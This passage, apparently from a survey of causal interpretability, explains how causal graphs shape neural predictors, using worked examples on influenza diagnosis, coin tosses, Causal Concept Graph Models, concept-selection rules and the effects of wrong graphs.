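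The guarantee fails if the true model is not among the candidate models. When a classifier bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could certify a wrong answer about interventions on that unit without warning. Twenty more randomly chosen interventions showed that 69% of these certificates were wrong.

Testing a model of diet and blood pressure requires changing what people eat, which is harder than editing pictures. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) proposes searching for the intervention that would most challenge a causal generator, which could make a small number of real experiments more informative. It also notes that such a generator's causal answers depend on its graph, its structural restrictions and the range of its data. If the hidden factor in the diet example also affected sodium, the front-door calculation would still produce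 46.9% from the same records, but that might no longer be the diet's effect.

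## Predicting with a causal graph: reversed arrows, causal concepts and wrong graphs

The causal networks described so far run from causes to effects because they are built to generate data. A predictor often has to work in the other direction. For example, influenza causes fever, but a doctor sees the fever and infers influenza, so a network that makes the same inference has an arrow from fever to influenza.

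Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have influenza. A fever affects 80% of them and 5% of the other patients. Among patients with a fever, the share with influenza is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 64\%$$

About 2% of patients without a fever have influenza, compared with 64% of those with one. A module that learns these two percentages predicts well, but a change elsewhere can make it inaccurate, just as resetting the timer made the sprinkler a less reliable guide to the season. If the share of all patients who have influenza rises to 30% in winter, the share among those with a fever rises from 64% to 87%.

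The reversed arrow also gives the wrong answer about treatment. If paracetamol brings a patient's fever down, the module's estimate of the probability of influenza drops from 64% to 2%, but the patient is still infected. This doesn't matter to a doctor who only wants to diagnose untreated patients in the same season, so a reversed arrow can be a good design for prediction.

### Two coins and a missing arrow

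Reversing a whole graph can require arrows that the causal graph doesn't have. Suppose we toss two fair coins, $A$ and $B$, and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Let $C$ be 1 if at least one coin shows heads and 0 otherwise. The causal graph is $A \to C \leftarrow B$, with no arrow between the coins because neither affects the other.

Now suppose a network is given $C = 1$ and has to infer how the coins landed. Three outcomes remain, all equally likely, and $A$ shows heads in two of them, so its probability of heads is 2/3, as is $B$'s. A flat design gives each coin its own module, which takes $C$ as input and outputs 2/3. The design then multiplies the two coins' probabilities to get the probability of each combination.

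| $A$ | $B$ | True probability | Separate modules | With an arrow from $A$ to $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/3 × 0 = 0 |

The separate modules give two tails a probability of 1/9, although $C = 1$ rules this out. Each module is as accurate as it can be by itself, so testing the modules one at a time would reveal no fault, and more training wouldn't help.

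Letting the module for $B$ also read $A$ fixes this. The module then outputs 1 when $A$ is tails and 1/2 when $A$ is heads, which gives the correct probabilities in the last column. An arrow from $B$ to $A$ would work equally well. Neither arrow means that one coin affects the other. The coins are unrelated until someone learns $C$, after which learning how one coin landed also gives information about the other.

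$A$ and $B$ could be two infections, at least one of which must be present to explain a fever. Separate modules would leave a 1/9 chance that a feverish patient has neither. If a test ruled out the first infection, the second module would still give the second infection a probability of 2/3, when it should be 1.

A plain concept bottleneck has the same weakness, because it predicts each concept from the input independently of the others. The errors appear when the input leaves several combinations possible. If a photograph shows both coins clearly, each module outputs nearly 0 or 1, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't cause significant errors.

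### Concepts joined by a graph

Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, put arrows between the concepts. They object to the plain bottleneck's assumptions that concepts are independent of one another given the input and that every concept directly causes the label. Their network (Causal CGM) treats the label like any other variable and lets any variable depend on any other, as long as the arrows form no loop.

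The network processes an image as follows:

1. An encoder computes two lists of numbers for each variable $j$. One, $c_j^+$, describes the variable as present, and the other, $c_j^-$, describes it as absent.
2. For variables with no parents in the graph, a small module estimates from these lists the probability $p_j$ that the variable is present.
3. The network blends the two lists into $e_j = p_j c_j^+ + (1-p_j)c_j^-$.
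4. Each variable with parents has a module $f_i$ that reads the parents' blends, each multiplied by the weight $a_{ij}$ of its arrow, and outputs $p_i$. The network then blends the lists for variable $i$ in the same way, and continues until it reaches the end of the graph.

If $p_j = 0.8$, $c_j^+ = (2, 1)$ and $c_j^- = (0, 3)$, the blend is $(1.6, 1.4)$. If a user confirms that the variable is present, the blend becomes $(2, 1)$.

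During training, each module receives the true values of the other variables instead of predicted ones. The modules therefore need to run in order only after training, and they learn to respond to correct values, as in the independent training of a concept bottleneck.

The blends improve accuracy but weaken the guarantees that come from the arrows. Dominici and colleagues note that if one variable is not an ancestor of another in the graph, a user can prove that changing the first has no effect on the second. This holds for the named values, but the lists can leak information. Even if the graph has no route from "gender" to the label, the list for "wearing lipstick" could carry information about gender to the label.

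### Where the graph comes from

Designers can take the graph from experts, or run a causal discovery algorithm on the concept labels and keep the resulting graph fixed during training. They can also fix some arrows in advance and learn the rest during training.

In the main version of the method, the network learns the whole graph along with everything else. The starting weight of each arrow comes from conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain one label remains when another is known. Training adjusts the weights and drops those below a threshold. A penalty discourages loops:

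$$L_{\text{loop}} = \text{Tr}\left[\left(I + \frac{\beta}{k}\, A \circ A\right)^{k}\right] - k$$

Here $A$ is the table of arrow weights, $A \circ A$ is the same table with every weight squared, $k$ is the number of variables and $\beta$ is a setting. $I$ is a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and Tr adds up the diagonal. The penalty is above zero only if some route along the arrows returns to its start. With two variables, $\beta = 1$, and arrows of weight 0.6 and 0.5 in opposite directions, the penalty is $0.36 \times 0.25 / 2 = 0.045$. Removing either arrow makes it zero. If weak loops survive training, the method removes their weakest arrows.

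The penalty forces each relationship to have a single direction, but it doesn't determine which one. The labels don't always determine it either, because they record what occurs together. Dominici and colleagues say that a learned graph represents the model's inference, not necessarily the process behind the data.

### How a correction spreads

One of the test datasets, dSprites, has pictures of simple shapes whose properties follow rules. A heart on the right is large, a heart at the top is red, and the label is positive if the object is both red and large. Suppose the picture shows a heart in the top right corner, but the network classifies it as a square and therefore gets its size and colour wrong too. If the graph follows the rules, a user who corrects the shape also changes the size, the colour and the label. In a plain bottleneck, the same correction would not change the size or colour,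 because those modules take only the picture as input.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labelled facial attributes, seven corrections raised the accuracy of the uncorrected variables by about 15 percentage points. Plain bottlenecks reached a similar gain only after users corrected every concept. The paper also reports gains of up to about 25 points in the accuracy of other concepts, although the plotted gains appear to stay closer to 10. In plain bottlenecks, the gain on other concepts is zero by design.

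Corrections spread only along the arrows, which can be a limitation. In the coin example, with an arrow from $A$ to $B$, correcting $A$ to tails rightly sets $B$ to heads, but correcting $B$ to tails leaves the probability that $A$ is heads at 2/3, although $A$ must then be heads. The network treats the correction as if someone had turned coin $B$ over by hand, which would reveal nothing about $A$. But a radiologist who corrects a concept is reporting what the X-ray shows, and that can be evidence about the concept's causes as well as its effects.

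### What the graph cost in accuracy

The table gives the average accuracy over all variables, including the label. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and Checkmark is a small artificial dataset.

| Model | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.2% | 99.5% | 79.6% | 94.9% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.3% | 99.6% | 79.0% | 92.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 89.1% | 99.5% | 79.2% | 92.0% |
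| Causal CGM, graph from discovery algorithm | 89.4% | 99.4% | 78.4% | – |
| Causal CGM, learned graph | 88.2% | 99.4% | 78.2% | 93.3% |

Dominici and colleagues wanted to come within about a percentage point of the alternatives. Compared with the best model, the version with a learned graph misses this target on three datasets, though never by much more than two points. On CIFAR-10, where the discovery algorithm was too slow, the learned-graph version beats both of the other concept-based models.

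In another test, of "blocking", the researchers fixed all the variables that a cause feeds directly, changed the cause, and checked whether a more distant effect still responded. The remaining effect was exactly zero on every dataset in Causal CGMs and close to 100% of the original in the plain bottlenecks. The zero confirms that the program works, but the architecture already guaranteed it. The plain bottlenecks could hardly have done well, because each of their concepts feeds the label directly, with no variables in between to fix.

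The CelebA examples also suggest that the direction of a learned arrow can be arbitrary. In one learned graph, the network predicts "wearing lipstick" from "attractive". In another example, a user asks what would happen if the person wore lipstick, and "attractive" changes from no to yes. This requires a path from lipstick to attractiveness, which would form a loop with the arrow in the first example, so the two examples presumably come from different trained networks.

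### When two good models give different answers

A question such as "What if this person had not smiled?" can have two meanings. It can mean setting the network's "smiling" value to 0 and rerunning the later modules. It can also mean finding what the network would predict for the same person without the smile, when everything else in the face that smiling affects would change too.

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, study the second meaning. They call a class of models causally interpretable with respect to a question if all models in the class that match the same observed data yield the same answer to it. Each model includes the predictor and the process that generates the features and the image.

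Predictors that read the image directly never meet this standard. One might respond to the smile and another to an unrecorded factor that always accompanies a smile in the data, so the two would agree on every photograph. If the smile disappeared and the other factor remained, only the first would change its prediction.

Predictors that read only named concepts can fail too. In one example, the features are gender, smiling and high cheekbones, and smiling affects the cheekbones. They look high in 60% of smiling faces and 30% of the others. The predictor calls a face attractive if the person smiles or has high cheekbones. Given a photograph of a smiling man with high cheekbones, the prediction without the smile depends on whether his cheekbones would still look high. Two models of faces both fit the percentages:

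- In the first, a smiling face and a non-smiling face are separate matters of chance. His cheekbones when he smiles are no guide to how they would look otherwise, so the answer is the general rate of 0.3.
- In the second, 60% of people have cheekbones that can look high. For half of these people they always do, and for the other half only during a smile. The man must belong to the 60%, so the answer is 0.5.

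Other models that fit the same percentages would give answers anywhere from 0 to 0.5. This uncertainty is about how the face would change, not about the predictor, which is completely readable, with one short rule and three named inputs.

### Which concepts a predictor may use

Hwang and colleagues prove a rule for avoiding this. A predictor may use the features that the question changes and any features that those do not affect, directly or indirectly. If it uses anything else, two models with the same data can disagree. For the question about smiling, the predictor may use smiling, gender, age and hair colour, but not the cheekbones.

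The designer needs to know only what smiling affects, which is much less than the full causal graph. The answer then comes from a formula. If $t$ stands for the features that the predictor reads other than smiling, and $x$ is the image,

$$P(\hat y \text{ without the smile} \mid x) = \sum_t P(\hat y \mid \text{no smile},\, t)\; P(t \mid x)$$

Suppose the concept module gives a 90% chance that the person is young, and the predictor gives non-smiling young people a score of 0.5 and non-smiling older people 0.3. The answer is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.48$.

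The rule excludes any predictor that reads the image alongside the concepts, including through a side channel, because changing a feature changes the image. Hwang and colleagues also cite Causal Concept Graph Models (Causal CGMs) as an attempt to add causal structure, and say that such methods frequently lack a guarantee of consistent answers. The two groups are largely answering different questions. A trained Causal CGM responds in one definite way when a user sets a value, but another network trained on the same data with the same accuracy may respond differently.

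### The price of a consistent answer

Hwang and colleagues prove that, for a given list of questions, there is always a single largest set of concepts that meets the rule. They also prove that adding a question about a new feature can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A predictor with fewer concepts has less information to use, so they describe a fundamental trade-off between causal interpretability and accuracy.

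They measured this on 60,000 artificial pictures of coloured digits, some with a bar at the top. High digits (5 to 9) usually have a bar and low digits usually don't, and the label depends on the digit, the colour and the bar. To estimate the effect of changing the digit, a predictor must leave out the bar. The model that used all three features predicted labels most accurately, but its estimates of this effect were far from the truth. The models that used digit and colour, or digit alone, estimated it correctly. All the models correctly estimated the effect of changing the colour, which affects no other feature.

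Under the equations that generated the data, the best possible predictor is right 90% of the time with all three features, about 85% with digit and colour, and about 69% with the digit alone. Leaving out the third feature therefore lowers the best possible accuracy by about five percentage points. The loss in other tasks could be larger or almost nothing, depending on how much information the excluded concepts add to those that remain.

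On CelebA, the predictor that used smiling and gender gave people a consistently higher attractiveness score when they smiled. Predictors that also used high cheekbones, or high cheekbones and an open mouth, often did not. Hwang and colleagues note that the first result agrees with common sense. But nobody knows the true answers for these photographs, and the consistency is weak evidence because the predictor was linear. If its weight for smiling is positive, a smile must raise every score.

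The theory also assumes that the predictor reads the true concepts, but in these experiments the researchers trained the concept module and the predictor together, which can cause leakage. Even a correct answer applies only to the reduced predictor. A hospital that already uses a more accurate predictor with all the concepts would learn little about that predictor by building another that omits the difficult part.

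### Missing, extra and reversed arrows

A designer's graph will often contain mistakes. A missing arrow forces the network to treat two variables as independent when they aren't, as the separate coin modules did. Once $C = 1$ is known, each coin carries about 0.25 bits of information about the other, and no amount of training lets the separate modules use it.

An extra arrow does less harm to predictions, because with enough data the network can learn to ignore it, but it gives a reader more to trace. In the sprinkler graph, the season can affect the pavement through the rain or through the sprinkler. A needless arrow from rain to sprinkler adds a third route, and one from the season straight to the pavement adds a fourth. The reader has to check each added route before concluding that it has no effect.

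The Checkmark dataset is small enough to work out the effect of each mistake exactly. It has three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. $c$ is the inverse of $b$, so it is positive when $b$ is negative. The label $d$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both positive. The true graph therefore has arrows from $a$ and $b$ to $d$, and from $b$ to $c$. The results in the table hold if the network reads the numbers correctly and $a$ and $b$ are each positive half the time, independently. The last column shows the result of starting with $a$ and $b$ positive and then setting $c$ to positive by hand.

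| Graph | Accuracy on $d$ | Predicted $d$ after setting $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 100% | 1 (correct) |
| Arrow from $b$ to $c$ reversed | 100% | 0 |
| Extra arrow from $c$ to $d$ | 100% | 0 or 1, depending on training |
| Arrow from $b$ to $d$ missing | 75% | Unaffected, but uncertain |

With the reversed arrow, a positive $c$ makes the network predict that $b$ is negative and change the label. With the extra arrow, the module for $d$ can use $b$, $c$ or any mixture of the two, because each determines the other in the data. Only the missing arrow reduces accuracy, so a designer choosing among these graphs by accuracy would have no reason to reject the reversed or extra arrow.

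The rule for choosing concepts has the opposite weakness. If a designer wrongly believes that smiling affects hair colour, the predictor loses a useful concept but its answers stay consistent. If the designer doesn't know that smiling affects the cheekbones, the predictor keeps a concept it should have dropped.

The digit experiment shows the result of such an oversight, although Hwang and colleagues did not present it as a test of wrong graphs. A designer who missed the arrow from digit to bar would think all three features were allowed and pick the most accurate model. Suppose this model has learned the rule behind the labels and outputs 1 if there is a bar or if the colour is not the usual one for the digit. Given a picture of a high digit with a bar, in the colour that usually goes with low digits, the designer would expect the output to be 1 even if the digit were low, because they would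 assume that the bar stays. In fact the bar would probably disappear, and the output would be 0.

The earlier experiments with wrong graphs fit this pattern, though their tasks differ too much for a close comparison. Randomizing the links in the biological networks mostly left their accuracy intact, but the candidate models of Khanzadeh and colleagues often gave wrong answers about interventions when none of them had a route that the real classifier had.

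The two versions of Causal CGM provide weaker evidence of the same kind. The version that learns its graph and the version that takes its graph from the discovery algorithm differed in accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. There was no reason to think either set of graphs was correct, so the result shows only that accuracy is a poor guide to which set to believe.

### Tracing the model and explaining the world

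A network can be easy to trace and wrong about causes. Dominici and colleagues give the example of a model that infers smoking from lung cancer, and the risk of a heart attack from smoking. It may predict heart attacks well, and a reader can follow each step, but the first step runs backwards, since smoking causes lung cancer. If a surgeon removed a patient's tumour and someone updated the record, the model would lower its estimate of the probability that the patient smokes, and therefore its estimate of their heart attack risk.

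*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two terms for this distinction. A model is causally transparent if a user can understand the causal structure of its decisions. It is causally reliable if that structure matches the world, which transparency doesn't guarantee.

An auditor often needs transparency. Suppose a model estimates income from gender and uses the estimate to predict heart attacks. The model has an arrow from gender to income whether or not that arrow describes society accurately, and an auditor who considers it unfair can have it removed. A doctor who wants to know whether a higher income would prevent heart attacks needs evidence about people, which the model's structure can't provide.

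*Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) notes that someone could deliberately draw a false graph to hide a model's bias. For example, a bank could use applicants' postcodes and publish a graph with no arrow from ethnicity to postcode. The graph would imply that ethnicity has no effect on loans. The network would indeed never read ethnicity, but if ethnicity affects where people live, it would still affect loans through postcode. The paper responds that the same method exposes the bias once someone supplies an appropriate graph. That is true, but an outsider would have to know the right graph and persuade others to accept it.

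Even inside the network, a named concept may not be the cause of the output. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe a bird classifier that may report "has red plumage" for every cardinal while its prediction depends on the crest. They add a layer of concepts to an existing network and train it to meet several conditions. The concepts that are present should account for the output, and their separate contributions should add up to their combined contribution. If two concepts contribute 0.3 and 0.1 alone but 0.6 together, training penalizes the difference of 0.2. Replacing an absent concept with its present version should leave the output unchanged.

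The last condition stops irrelevant concepts from influencing the result, but it may make some what-if questions useless. A user who asks what would happen if an absent concept were present may be told that nothing would change, because training rewarded that response. Rountree and colleagues tested the method on simulated aircraft, a driving game and bird photographs. They specify that every effect they discuss is a concept's effect on the model's output, so an explanation of why a simulated aircraft climbed describes the network that controls it, not aerodynamics.

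Quinn and colleagues want more than this from scientific models. They expect a model's behavior to describe how nature behaves, and they add that the data typically come from a carefully designed experiment. Whether the model can describe nature depends largely on that experiment. If researchers assign diets at random, the way they collected the data supports an arrow from diet to blood pressure. If they only record what people eat, that arrow is still an assumption, even though the network may be just as easy to trace.
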